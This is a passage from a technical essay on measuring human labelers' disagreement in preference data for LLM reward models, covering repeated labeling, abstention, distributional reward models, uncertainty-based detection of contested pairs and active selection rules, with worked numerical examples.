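The average direction of the labels also reflects how often people choose each answer, not how much they care. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) restates an earlier result that anonymous choices are not enough to learn the average score across different kinds of users. Suppose everyone scores A 0.4 points above B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 60% of choices go to A. A also gets about 60% of choices if 60% of people score A five points higher and 40% score B ten points higher, but the average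 gap then favors B by one point.

### Asking the same people again

Repeating the question can reveal the firm camps. A labeler with lean m picks A with probability (1 + m)/2 and B with probability (1 − m)/2. Two choices by this labeler differ if A comes first and then B, or the reverse, which has probability

2 × (1 + m)/2 × (1 − m)/2 = (1 − m²)/2

Averaged over all labelers, this is (1 − mean of m²)/2. Two different labelers chosen at random differ with probability (1 − μ²)/2, by the same reasoning. Since a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, subtracting one from the other gives

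disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2

Suppose 30% of labelers always choose A, 30% always choose B, and 40% flip a coin. Two random labelers differ half the time. A random labeler asked twice gives different answers 20% of the time, because only the coin flippers change their answers, and they do so half the time. The gap is 30 points, so τ is 0.6.

Both rates have to come from the same pairs, so the three-day memory study, in which no two people judged the same pair, can't supply them. The test also assumes that the second choice depends only on the labeler's lean. Someone who remembers choosing A and repeats it to seem consistent will look firmer than they are, and so will someone who always clicks the answer on the left. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were, then rated some pairs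 again after a long delay with the answers in the opposite order. The same design would work for preferences. The delay makes people less likely to remember their first choice, and swapping the answers makes a habit of clicking left show up as inconsistency. If the delay is very long, though, people may change their minds for good reasons.

Developers may also be able to detect wavering with fewer repeated comparisons. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found that labelers who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, while re-reading was more common among those who agreed. The paper interprets going back and forth as a sign of indecision. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes response time as an extra signal when labelers have different preferences. Developers can record both signals during the first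 choice, but they would still need some repeats to check whether the labelers who respond slowly or go back and forth are the ones who later choose differently.

### Letting people abstain

An abstain option can separate people who waver from people who have no preference. Repeats can't, because both groups give unrelated answers when forced to choose twice. If labelers abstain exactly when they have no preference, the share who abstain is α. In the example above, this would show how many of the 40% who answer at random are torn between the answers and how many don't mind which one wins. Repeats are still needed to tell a group that wavers from one with two firm camps, because nobody abstains in either.

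An abstain option also helps protect the estimate of the average direction of preference. Forced choices measure that direction correctly only if labelers with no preference are equally likely to pick either answer. Suppose 40% of labelers have no preference and always click the longer answer because it looks more thorough, while the rest split evenly. The longer answer wins 70–30, although the people with a preference are tied. Repeating the question would make the problem worse, because the labelers with no preference would pick the longer answer every time and be counted as firm supporters. Saravanan and colleagues show that if this bias is unknown, forced choices no longer identify even the average direction.

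"No preference" could still mean that the answers are equally good, that they can't be compared, or that the labeler doesn't want to judge. Separate buttons for a tie and for "can't compare" would show how many people choose each, if they understand the difference. Letting the same people abstain on two occasions would also show whether abstaining is a stable habit, and whether the people who abstain most tend to favor one side when they do choose. If they do, an abstain button removes more votes from that side than from the other.

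The button may also change behavior. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option shifted the answers dramatically. Some people who chose that option presumably had no opinion. Others may have had a weak opinion and chosen it because it was easier, in which case the abstention rate overstates α. Developers could check by asking a random sample of abstainers to choose anyway, twice. If their two choices match much more often than chance, many of them had a preference.

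### The price of a verdict on one pair

Saravanan and colleagues turn the estimates into a rule. If α is above a threshold, the developer should ask for richer feedback or abstain. If α is below that threshold but τ is above its own, the developer should personalize. Otherwise, the developer can treat the disagreement as noise and average it out.

They also prove how many labels are enough to apply this rule. Let Γ be the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold, Q the number of pairs, and δ the acceptable chance of getting any of them wrong. Each pair then needs

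- (32/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) people who judge it twice
- (128/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) people who judge it once
- (2/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) people who may abstain

Settling the status of a single pair, with a gap of 0.13 and 95% confidence, would take roughly 9,100 people judging it twice, 36,300 judging it once and 570 judging it with the option to abstain. Together, that is about seven times as many people as labeled NVIDIA's entire dataset. At 50 cents a label, it would cost about $27,500.

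The bound is very conservative. It requires each estimate's error to be less than half the distance to the threshold, although any error smaller than the full distance would give the same verdict. This alone quadruples the required sample sizes. The bound also counts single labels separately from repeats, even though each repeat contains two single labels. For an evenly split pair, a rough normal approximation suggests that having about 160 people judge it twice would put τ on the correct side of the threshold 95% of the time. That is still far more than the three to five labelers a pair usually gets.

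The paper's simulations use much smaller numbers. They cover 360 pairs, with both thresholds at 0.15. A third of the pairs have low τ and low α, a third have high τ, and a third have high α. The average directions are the same in each third, so single votes can't tell the three kinds apart. Each pair gets 512 single labels, 2 to 64 repeats, and 2 to 64 labels with abstention. Repeats alone miss the pairs with high α, and abstentions alone don't separate the other two kinds, so only using both reliably identifies all three.

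The gap in these simulations is also 0.13, but the bound requires a larger sample because it limits the chance of even one mistake among all the pairs. For 360 pairs, it would require more than 20,000 repeats per pair. The simulations measure the share of pairs that the rule gets right, which can be high even with some mistakes. By the same rough calculation as above, with 64 repeats, about 15% of the pairs with almost no persistent disagreement would still appear to have a lot.

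The validation also uses only simulated labelers. They have no memory of their first choice and use the abstain option perfectly, as the theorem assumes. The simulations confirm the algebra and give a sense of the sample sizes needed, but they don't test whether people behave this way.

Pooling similar pairs would reduce the number of labels needed for each pair. A developer could take several hundred questions about how to treat animals, with a few labelers and an occasional repeat for each, and estimate the average τ for the whole group. With about 500 repeats and 500 comparisons between different labelers, the estimate would be within roughly 0.12 of the true value 95% of the time. The developer would need to compare labelers only within the same pair, because mixing votes from different pairs would make differences between the questions look like disagreement between people. The average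 also wouldn't show how τ varies across pairs. A value of 0.5 could mean that every pair is moderately divisive, or that half have two firm camps and half have none.

### Hidden groups across many pairs

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that developers cannot find the camps from choices on many different pairs if each person makes only one choice between two answers, even with infinitely many people.

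In their model, every answer has measurable features, such as its length, and each person gives every feature a positive or negative weight. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the same weights with the signs reversed. If the first half prefers an answer with probability 80%, the other half prefers it with probability 20%, so every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone chose at random.

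Asking users to choose among three answers can show whether an even split comes from disagreement or indifference. Suppose the necklace question also has a medium-length answer. Half the users score the long answer +3, the medium one 0 and the short one −3, while the other half score them the opposite way. Any two of these answers split the vote evenly. When users choose among all three, the long and short answers get about 48% each and the medium one gets 5%. If users didn't care about length, each answer would get a third of the vote.

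A theorem from econometrics generalizes this, and Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to preference data. One choice from each person among three or more answers is enough to recover the distribution of weights if the answers vary enough, extreme weights are rare enough, and people's weights are unrelated to the prompts and answers they see. The last condition often fails when labelers write their own prompts, as in PRISM. The theorem also assumes a particular formula for how people choose, which Saravanan and colleagues' results don't require.

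The alternative is to collect many two-way choices from each person and record who made them. But the number of choices needed from each person grows with the number of features in the reward model, and realistic systems have a very large number of features.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. The algorithm sorted people into groups and trained a separate model for each. With two-way choices, the best model for each of the opposite personalities predicted its preferences correctly 52% and 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With three-way choices, accuracy rose to 58% for both. Models trained on plenty of data with the true personalities known reached 76% and 77%. The third option therefore gave a modest gain, some of which may arise because choosing one of three answers rejects two and so provides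 more data.

### Firm readings look like firm values

None of these methods reveals what the camps disagree about. Suppose half the labelers always read "Pretend you are a postgresql server" as a request for a simulation, and the rest always read it as a request for a description. Two labelers picked at random will differ half the time, nobody will change their choice, and τ will be 1. Two moral camps on the pet question would produce the same numbers. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that persistent disagreement may come from lasting values, different standards of evaluation, or hidden interpretations of the task.

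In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people agreed only weakly on whether two answers had similar meanings (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33), yet each person's ratings were highly stable when pairs came back in reverse order. This disagreement is unlikely to be a clash of values, since it is about whether two texts mean the same thing. People probably apply different standards of similarity.

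A high τ alone is therefore a poor reason to personalize. Clarifying the question and asking again gives the most direct evidence about what divides the camps. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise if fixing mistakes or improving the task can resolve it, and as signal if labelers have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. To clarify the question, the developer first has to know what is unclear. In an example from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), labelers may classify "Berlin" in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided" as either a place or an organization. A rule about city names that stand for governments fixes this. No rule can settle whether a text containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech, because that depends on who wrote it, so labelers need to be told about the author. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) calls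 the first problem ambiguity and the second impossibility. When labelers compare responses, they need a new instruction if "better" is vaguely defined, but for the database prompt they need information about the user.

A single clarification can be misleading, since some people would change their choice anyway and others may take the new text as a hint about the right answer. Randomly assigning labelers to three versions of the prompt works better. One group sees the original prompt again, another learns that the user wants a simulation, and the third learns that the user wants a description. If choices follow the stated purpose, the original split came from different readings of the prompt, but if people choose the same answer under every version, it probably didn't.

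Labelers' reasons can also help, particularly if they give them early. When Wu switched the answers, people readily justified choices they had never made, so an explanation written afterward is weak evidence. Developers could instead ask labelers what the user seems to want before showing them either answer. A labeler who writes "practice with database commands" has no choice to defend yet. If these descriptions predict the votes, different readings of the prompt are a likely cause of the split.

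The hardest case is a labeler who understands the prompt but uses "helpful" to mean something else. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend three methods that go beyond checking consistency:

- Differential item functioning analysis takes people from different groups who score alike overall and looks for particular items on which they still differ. If two groups agree about most answers but one consistently rates sympathetic answers as more helpful, the word may mean different things to them.
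- Factor analysis across groups checks whether ratings go together in the same way for everyone. For the psychiatrists' empathy and boundaries scores, they didn't.
- In cognitive interviews, labelers explain in their own words what a question asks and how they reached an answer.

These methods detect when labelers use a criterion differently, but they don't show whether values explain the difference. To find that out, the developer still has to give labelers a definition of the criterion and see whether they accept it.

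### A combined protocol

These methods fit together in an order that uses the cheap ones first:

1. Collect labels with separate buttons for a tie and for "can't compare", and record which choices come from the same person.
2. Show a small share of the pairs to the same people again after several days, with the answers swapped. Estimate τ for each kind of prompt, and set aside kinds where most people abstain or waver.
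3. Where τ is high, ask labelers what they think the user wants, then randomly assign them the original prompt or one of the clarified versions.
4. If a split survives, give everyone the same facts and the same definition of the criterion, and ask whether they accept both. Interview a few people from each side.
5. Ask those who still disagree whether choosing the other answer would be a mistake, which helps to separate taste from value.

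Applied to pairs like the three running examples, the protocol might produce the following results. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Database | Necklace | Pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people differ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One person differs when asked twice | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Persistent disagreement (τ) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Two people differ after clarification | 8% | 48% | 45% |
| Labelers who call the other choice a mistake | 15% | 10% | 80% |

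The database pair has the most persistent disagreement of the three, but almost all of it disappears once labelers know what the user wants. A developer who relied only on repeat labels would have judged it the most likely value dispute. The necklace split remains after clarification, but many labelers waver and few think the other side is wrong, which suggests a difference in taste. On the pet pair, labelers stick to their choices, clarification changes little, and most see the other choice as a mistake.

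Even then, the developer has to decide what to do with the pet pair. *Data Annotation as Measurement* suggests better instructions and a revised labeling scheme, both when instructions are unclear and when judgments depend on implicit values. On the pet pair, though, a stricter instruction would only settle the dispute for the labelers. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) treats the developer's decision as an explicit design choice. Developers can tighten the definitions and add tie-breaking rules, or change the format so that it records more than one legitimate answer.

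## Whether a reward model's uncertainty finds the questions people dispute

Going back to labelers with repeats and clearer questions takes time and money. Using a reward model to identify the contested pairs would be much cheaper, and the second claim in the worry about value disputes assumes that the model's uncertainty can do this. Zhang and colleagues tested the simplest version of the claim, that a small gap between two answers' scores marks a pair people dispute, and found that it worked no better than guessing.

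### Small gaps and ties

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with eight billion parameters on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 new pairs from each. Some models learned from choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. Others, on HelpSteer2 only, learned to predict the 1-to-5 scores that labelers had given each answer. They trained one version of each kind on a single combined label per pair and another on every labeler's vote. They also tested two much larger public models, Skywork and Nemotron, on MultiPref.

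The score-predicting model trained on combined labels gave the two answers scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when labelers agreed on a winner. The average gap was 1.22 on contested pairs, and 1.34 on those where labelers significantly preferred opposite answers. It was smallest, at 0.86, on pairs that most labelers considered a tie. A small gap was therefore a better sign that labelers found the answers equally good than that they disagreed.

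Zhang and colleagues measured detection with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen strongly contested pair as more likely to be contested than a randomly chosen other pair. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5. With a small gap taken as a sign that a pair was contested, the ordinary reward models scored between 0.400 and 0.494.

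Most of these figures are compatible with chance. If the test sets contain strongly contested pairs at the same rate as the full datasets, there are only about 55 in MultiPref and 75 in HelpSteer2, so results within 0.07 or 0.08 of 0.5 could easily arise by chance. Only Nemotron's 0.400 is clearly below 0.5. Its gaps tended to be wider on contested pairs, so a developer who treated wide gaps as the warning, instead of narrow ones, would get 0.600.

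An AI judge, a language model told to pick the better answer or declare a tie, behaved similarly. On MultiPref it named a winner for 74% of contested pairs, 73% of pairs with an agreed winner and 43% of agreed ties. On HelpSteer2 the figures were closer together, at 57%, 65% and 52%.

A small gap isn't a dependable sign of a tie either. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 people judged each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts. Reward-model scores matched the average human judgment less well on pairs that people considered similar in quality and on pairs they disagreed about. Part of this drop is probably statistical, because the average preference on such pairs is always near zero, leaving little variation for the scores to match.

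### How training hides a dispute

Suppose people split 60–40 on each of a thousand similar questions about animals. If one randomly chosen labeler judges each question, about 600 labels go one way and 400 the other. A reward model can learn a 60% probability from these labels, even though no single question shows any disagreement. If the developer instead uses the majority vote of five labelers per question, about 68% of the labels favor the more popular side. With 101 labelers the share rises to 98%, so collecting more votes and keeping only the majority hides more of the dispute.

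Training on every vote should avoid this, but it hardly helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The Bradley–Terry model's AUROC went from 0.458 to 0.438 on MultiPref and from 0.482 to 0.489 on HelpSteer2. Its predictions became less confident, but this also happened on pairs where labelers agreed. On those pairs in MultiPref, the average probability it gave its preferred answer fell from 79% to 67%.

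*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic limit of Bradley–Terry models. Such a model gives each answer a single score, so it can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. The gap shrinks in the same way whether labelers are strongly divided or don't mind which answer wins. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead proposes training AI judges to predict the full distribution of human judgments.

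### Uncertainty that more data would remove

Selection methods often use something more refined than the gap. They distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain because the labels themselves vary. A common way to estimate the two is to train several models on the same task and compare their predictions. For a model that gives answer A a probability p of winning, the entropy in bits is

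H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction, and it splits into two parts:

entropy of the average = removable part + average of the models' entropies

Here are two sets of four models, both of which give A an average probability of 0.5:

| Probability of A in each model | Total | Average within models | Removable |
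|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.95, 0.05, 0.9, 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.38 bits | 0.62 bits |

In the first set, every model predicts an even split, so further labels should change nothing. In the second, the models make fairly firm predictions that contradict each other, which suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer. A gap computed from the average prediction would be zero in both cases.

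If the estimates are good, a well-documented human dispute should look like the first row. The removable part of the entropy would then detect disputes poorly, almost by design, which matters for methods that use it to pick pairs for labeling. The remaining part should do better, but it also includes ties and guesses. Saravanan and colleagues showed that single forced choices don't distinguish firmly opposed camps from people who waver, so splitting the entropy of those votes can't recover the distinction.

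*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating the part of a reward model's uncertainty that more data could remove. It explicitly assumes that each answer has one fixed true score and that labels vary only by chance, with probabilities that depend on the difference between the two answers' scores. Under this assumption, a population split into camps of 60% for A and 40% for B is the same as one in which everyone would choose A 60% of the time. This simplification is reasonable for deciding where a model needs more data, but it rules out distinguishing the two populations, which a search for value disputes must do.

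*RewardUQ* tests the methods on whether they predict the preferred answer and whether their probabilities are calibrated, meaning that predictions of 75% come true about 75% of the time. A calibrated model can still fail to identify any of the disputed pairs. Suppose people are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and a model gives one answer 75% on every pair, choosing the agreed answer where there is one. Its predictions come true 75% of the time overall, so it is calibrated, but it gives contested and agreed pairs the same probability. Smaller models' predictions also clustered more around 50%, although a model's size has no bearing on how much people disagree.

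The spread among separately trained reward models is supposed to measure the uncertainty that more data would remove, but it may not. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, reversed a growing share of the labels in their training data. Aleatoric uncertainty, which more data can't remove, should rise until half the labels are reversed and then fall, since a consistently reversed preference is easy to learn. A model they designed to predict a range of scores followed this pattern. The spread among five separately trained models didn't, which is not a failure in itself because it isn't meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty. But the spread was also about the same for ordinary chat as for unfamiliar legal questions and Japanese text, where more data would surely help. Random reversals are also a limited test because they affect all questions equally, as careless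 clicking would, whereas real disputes concentrate on particular questions.

### Models that predict a spread of scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed giving each answer a range of possible scores. Their target is "hidden context", which is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the labeler was or which criterion they applied. In one version, the model predicts a mean score μ and a spread σ for each answer, and

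P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread brings the probability closer to 50% even when the means are far apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that the spread isn't meant to capture a shortage of data and needn't disappear with unlimited labels.

They tried this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which some labelers had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. From the predicted scores they calculated

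r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves and not from hidden context. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when they mixed the two without telling the model which was which. The spread was useful, too. An ordinary model trained on the mixture preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. Another version of the method, which predicts probabilities for a list of possible scores, did so on 13% when the researchers ranked answers by the bottom end of their range.

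This is good evidence that a predicted spread can reveal a large conflict in a dataset. But the conflict came from two sets of instructions, so the labelers were answering different questions. That counts here as ambiguity, though a clash of values could produce the same numbers.

Finding individual contested pairs is harder. If two answers have equal means, the formula gives 50% whatever the spread, so an even split of votes doesn't show how wide the spread is. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by also using how strongly labelers preferred an answer. In their version, a labeler calls a tie if the two scores differ by less than 0.5, has a slight preference if they differ by up to 1.5, and has a significant preference beyond that. Suppose the score difference averages zero across labelers, so that votes without stated strength split evenly. If the standard deviation of the difference is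 1, about 38% of labelers call a tie and 7% significantly prefer each answer. If it is 3, only 13% call a tie and 31% significantly prefer each answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained this model on all the votes. To detect contested pairs, they took the gap between the two means and subtracted a multiple of the two spreads, so that a low result meant a likely dispute. They also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 to predict what share of labelers would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. They counted an answer as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 were likely.

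| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority label | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, direction of votes only | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, direction and strength | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | 0.648 |

The mean-and-spread model that used strength predicted labelers' choices about as well as Bradley–Terry, with 66% accuracy on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. The mean-and-spread model that used only direction was much less accurate, at 53% and 57%. On HelpSteer2, the two models' scores for detecting disputed questions were too close for a test of this size to separate them.

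Even the best of these detectors is weak. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 pairs are strongly contested, as in HelpSteer2, and that the detector's scores for contested and other pairs follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width. With an AUROC of 0.648, a developer who set aside the 100 pairs scored as most likely to be contested would find about 30 of the 150, compared with about 15 in a random 100.

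The test may make detectors look somewhat worse than they are, because three to five votes are a poor measure of whether a population is divided. If people are evenly split on a pair, four labelers will all choose the same answer one time in eight. If 80% of people agree, at least one of the four will dissent 59% of the time. Even a detector that predicted the true split perfectly would therefore appear to make mistakes. Datasets with 25 judgments per pair, like the one in *Artificial Hivemind*, would allow a fairer test.

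### Pinning down the spread

Another problem with these models is that choices alone can't determine the scale, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predicted choices the same. Fang and colleagues prove that two "anchors" can determine it. An anchor records whether an answer passes a fixed quality threshold. One threshold might separate bad answers from normal ones, and the other might separate normal ones from good ones.

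Suppose the thresholds are at −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of passing the lower one and a 16% chance of passing the higher one, its mean is 0 and its spread is 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2. The anchors supply two equations for each answer's two unknowns, its mean and its spread.

The scale problem doesn't explain why detection is so weak, because doubling all the estimated means and spreads doubles Zhang and colleagues' detection score for every pair and leaves the ranking of pairs unchanged. A more practical difficulty is that a model trained only on choices may not learn to separate quality from disagreement. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the estimated means and spreads were strongly correlated, and adding anchors weakened the correlation.

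Anchors also improved accuracy. A model trained on MultiPref went from 73% to as much as 82% on a standard test. But the anchors came from an existing reward model or from AI judges, so some of the gain may come from what those models had already learned about which answers are good. A single automatic verdict per answer also contains no information about how much people differ. Fang and colleagues discarded pairs with tied votes and didn't test whether the estimated spreads identify contested pairs.

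A bell curve may also be the wrong shape for a dispute, because it has one peak and two camps would produce two. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use a model that doesn't assume a shape. It turns random noise into a score step by step, and repeating this many times for one answer gives scores that can form several clusters. They compared these scores with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. The scores formed separate clusters for 38% of the answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, 56% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63% of those that received both low and high ratings.

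People's ratings differed by two or more points on about 53% of the answers with clustered scores, compared with 43% of all answers. Clustered scores are therefore a sign of disagreement, but about 47% of the answers that have them are false alarms. As a yes-or-no detector, clustering has an AUROC of roughly 0.59. This is in the same range as the models Zhang and colleagues tested, but it is for single answers and uses a different definition of disagreement.

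### The same question with images

Singh and Pakrashi (2026) ran a larger test with image recognition in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* They trained eight models on two collections of images that many people had labeled. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 test images of animals and vehicles, with about 50 labels each. FER+ has 3,572 test images of faces, with up to ten labels each for the emotion shown.

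Each model's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.24 to 0.35 on the objects and 0.41 to 0.55 on the faces. Averaging all eight models raised the highest correlation only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.57. On 50% of the objects and 34% of the faces, all eight models chose the same label but people disagreed.

That last comparison makes the problem look worse than it is, since one dissenter among 50 people counts as disagreement. The average disagreement on CIFAR-10H was about what two dissenters would produce. Model confidence also gave some indication of human disagreement. On images where the models' average confidence was above 95%, human disagreement was about a quarter lower than usual for objects and more than a third lower for faces. But a system that referred only its uncertain cases to a person would still decide many disputed ones by itself.

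Singh and Pakrashi blame the use of a single training label per image, which gives a model no sign that people disagreed. They note that the correlations were higher on FER+, where the training labels were majority votes, than on CIFAR-10H, where each image had one label from the start. The two datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the higher correlations don't show that majority votes preserve more disagreement.

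These correlations are still better than the results from small score gaps on preference data. A likely reason is that people disagree about a blurry photograph because of something in the image, and the model receives the same image. The text of two answers about necklaces doesn't show how much detail a particular labeler likes. A reward model could learn which topics and styles tend to divide people, but only from data that records their disagreements.

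### Disputes about what?

All these tests measure whether a model can tell that people disagree, not whether it can tell why. Wang and colleagues' diffusion model formed separate clusters about as often for disagreements over correctness as for disagreements over helpfulness. Most of the contested pairs that Zhang and colleagues read involved style or unclear prompts, so a much better detector trained on the same data would mostly find more pairs like the necklace and the database.

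The top of the ranking may be different. Zhang and colleagues used the five-way classifier to pick out the 50 benchmark prompts it predicted would be most divisive, and these involved a choice between complying and refusing far more often than the contested pairs in HelpSteer2 did. The benchmark's prompts differ from HelpSteer2's, and the researchers read the 50 themselves without collecting new votes, so the prompts may not divide people as much as predicted. Still, a developer looking for disputes like the one over disciplining a pet might do better to read the top of such a list than to label every pair with a small score gap.

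## Which pairs active selection sends to labelers

The worry about value disputes also assumes that active selection sends labelers more of them than a random draw would. Whether it does depends on the selection rule and on whether the model's predictions reflect the split among people. A rule that picks pairs with nearly tied scores plausibly would send more, but some rules pick pairs on which the model is confident, and others skip pairs whose outcome more labels wouldn't make easier to predict.

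### How four rules treat an evenly split pair

Suppose half of all labelers prefer one answer and half prefer the other. The model may have learned this split and give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, or it may confidently favor one.

| Rule | Sends labelers the pairs with | Model predicts the even split | Model confidently favors one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | the smallest gap between r(A) and r(B) | Picks the pair early | Skips it |
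| Highest entropy | the highest H(p) | Picks it early | Skips it |
| Greatest removable uncertainty | the highest H(average p) − average H(p), across copies of the model | Skips it | Skips it if the copies agree |
| Largest margin | the largest gap between r(A) and r(B) | Skips it | Picks it early |

With a single Bradley–Terry model, ranking pairs by smallest margin or by highest entropy gives the same order, because the preference probability p depends only on the score gap. Entropy falls from 1 bit at a gap of 0 to about 0.53 bits at a gap of 2.

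Zhao and Jun refine the smallest-margin idea by comparing the uncertainty about a gap with the gap's size. If a gap lies somewhere between 1 and 5, the winning answer is already clear, so another label adds little. A gap between −0.2 and 0.3 gets priority, even though that range is much narrower, because either answer could still win. The method is meant to identify the correct winner of every pair, and its theory assumes that each pair has one.

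The closer people are to an even split, the more labels it takes to establish which response they prefer. For a pair judged in isolation, it takes roughly 90 labels to show that a 60–40 lead is real and about 9,600 for a 51–49 lead. The actual method needs far fewer because labels on one pair also give information about similar pairs, but it still concentrates on pairs with a small lead. The rule treats a split over dogs the same as a split over bullet points.

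*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) allocates labels to each comparison in proportion to the variance of a single vote, p(1 − p). That variance is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90–10 split, so an evenly split comparison gets almost three times as many labels. This can be useful, because a developer who wants to know how people split needs more votes where they are divided. The risk is greater when a rule collects only one label for each of many contested pairs.

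*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) proposed the removable-uncertainty rule, which requests labels for the cases where plausible versions of a model make the most conflicting predictions. The rule skips a pair if every version gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, since none of that uncertainty is removable.

This rule can still pick disputes that are new to the model, since versions of the model may contradict each other on any unfamiliar topic. Retraining a large model after every label takes too long, as *BatchBALD* (2019) notes, so developers usually send labelers a whole batch from the top of the list. If the pool contains fifty similar questions about smacking dogs, the rule could select all of them before the model learns anything from the first.

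### Uncertain prompts, confident comparisons

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, combined uncertainty about the prompt with confidence about the pair. Their rule first has the model write several answers to each prompt and estimates how varied they are:

entropy of the prompt ≈ −(1/N) × Σ log π(answer | prompt)

where N is the number of answers, eight in the experiments. For the prompts with the highest entropy, the model writes two answers, and the rule picks the pairs with the largest gap between the scores that DPO implies. The goal is to find pairs where the model is "confidently wrong", because DPO learns most from those. It weights each example by 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. If the model gave A 88%, a label for B counts 0.88 and a label for A only 0.12.

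The prompt selection step seems more likely to find differences of taste than of values. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its words, so prompts that call for long answers get higher entropy. If a model is equally unsure of every word, a 356-word answer about necklaces contributes almost seven times as much to the entropy as a 53-word one. A request for a recipe in nonsense verse would rank high, while the pet question would rank low if the model always gives a similar short refusal, but higher if it sometimes complies.

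The pair step probably selects contested pairs at about the same rate as uncontested ones, because standard reward models score the two answers about as far apart when people are divided as when they agree. But on an evenly split pair, half the labelers will disagree with the model whichever answer it favors, and the rule treats each of their labels as the correction of a serious mistake.

Muldrew and colleagues checked the pairs the rule picked only for whether the model's prediction matched the label. GPT-4 supplied the labels and had to choose a winner even when neither answer was good. The tasks were continuing film reviews in a positive tone and summarizing Reddit posts, which leave little room for moral disputes.

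The name "preference certainty" can refer to opposite rules, so readers also need to check the formula. Muldrew and colleagues' original rule picks the pairs with the highest certainty, but *CoAct* (2026) uses it as a baseline and describes it as picking the pairs with the lowest. The two versions could send labelers almost completely different pairs.

### Why opposed labels cancel

Whether a model learns to predict an even split depends on the labels it gets. In Bradley–Terry training, a label for A pushes A's score up relative to B's by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the chance the model currently gives A. A label for B pushes it down in proportion to p. With a labels for A and b labels for B, the total push is

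a × (1 − p) − b × p

At p = 0.5, one label for each answer gives pushes of +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. In general, the pushes cancel when p equals A's share of the labels, so a six-to-four vote for A leads to a prediction of 60%. If the only label is for A, the push is 1 − p, which stays positive however high p gets because no opposing label was recorded to offset it.

Single labels on similar pairs can also cancel if they come from people on both sides. If one person judges 25 questions about smacking dogs, their labels won't cancel. Training for many passes over the same data may let a model memorize each label separately, without learning that similar pairs were labeled the other way. Muldrew and colleagues trained for 50 passes on one task and 70 on the other.

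### A pool of 1,000 pairs

To see how this affects selection over time, suppose a developer has 1,000 unlabeled pairs and buys 100 labels per round, one per pair.

- On 600 clear pairs, people agree, and all copies of the model give the preferred answer 95%.
- On 300 unfamiliar pairs, people agree, but the model has seen nothing similar.
- On 100 contested pairs, people split evenly, and the model has seen nothing similar here either.

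On the unfamiliar and contested pairs, the copies' predictions conflict and average 50%. Entropy is 1 bit for all 400 of these pairs and 0.29 bits for the clear ones, so the highest-entropy rule in effect draws at random from the 400. It picks about 75 unfamiliar pairs and 25 contested ones. Removable uncertainty is also equally high on all 400, so choosing the pairs with the most removable uncertainty gives the same mix.

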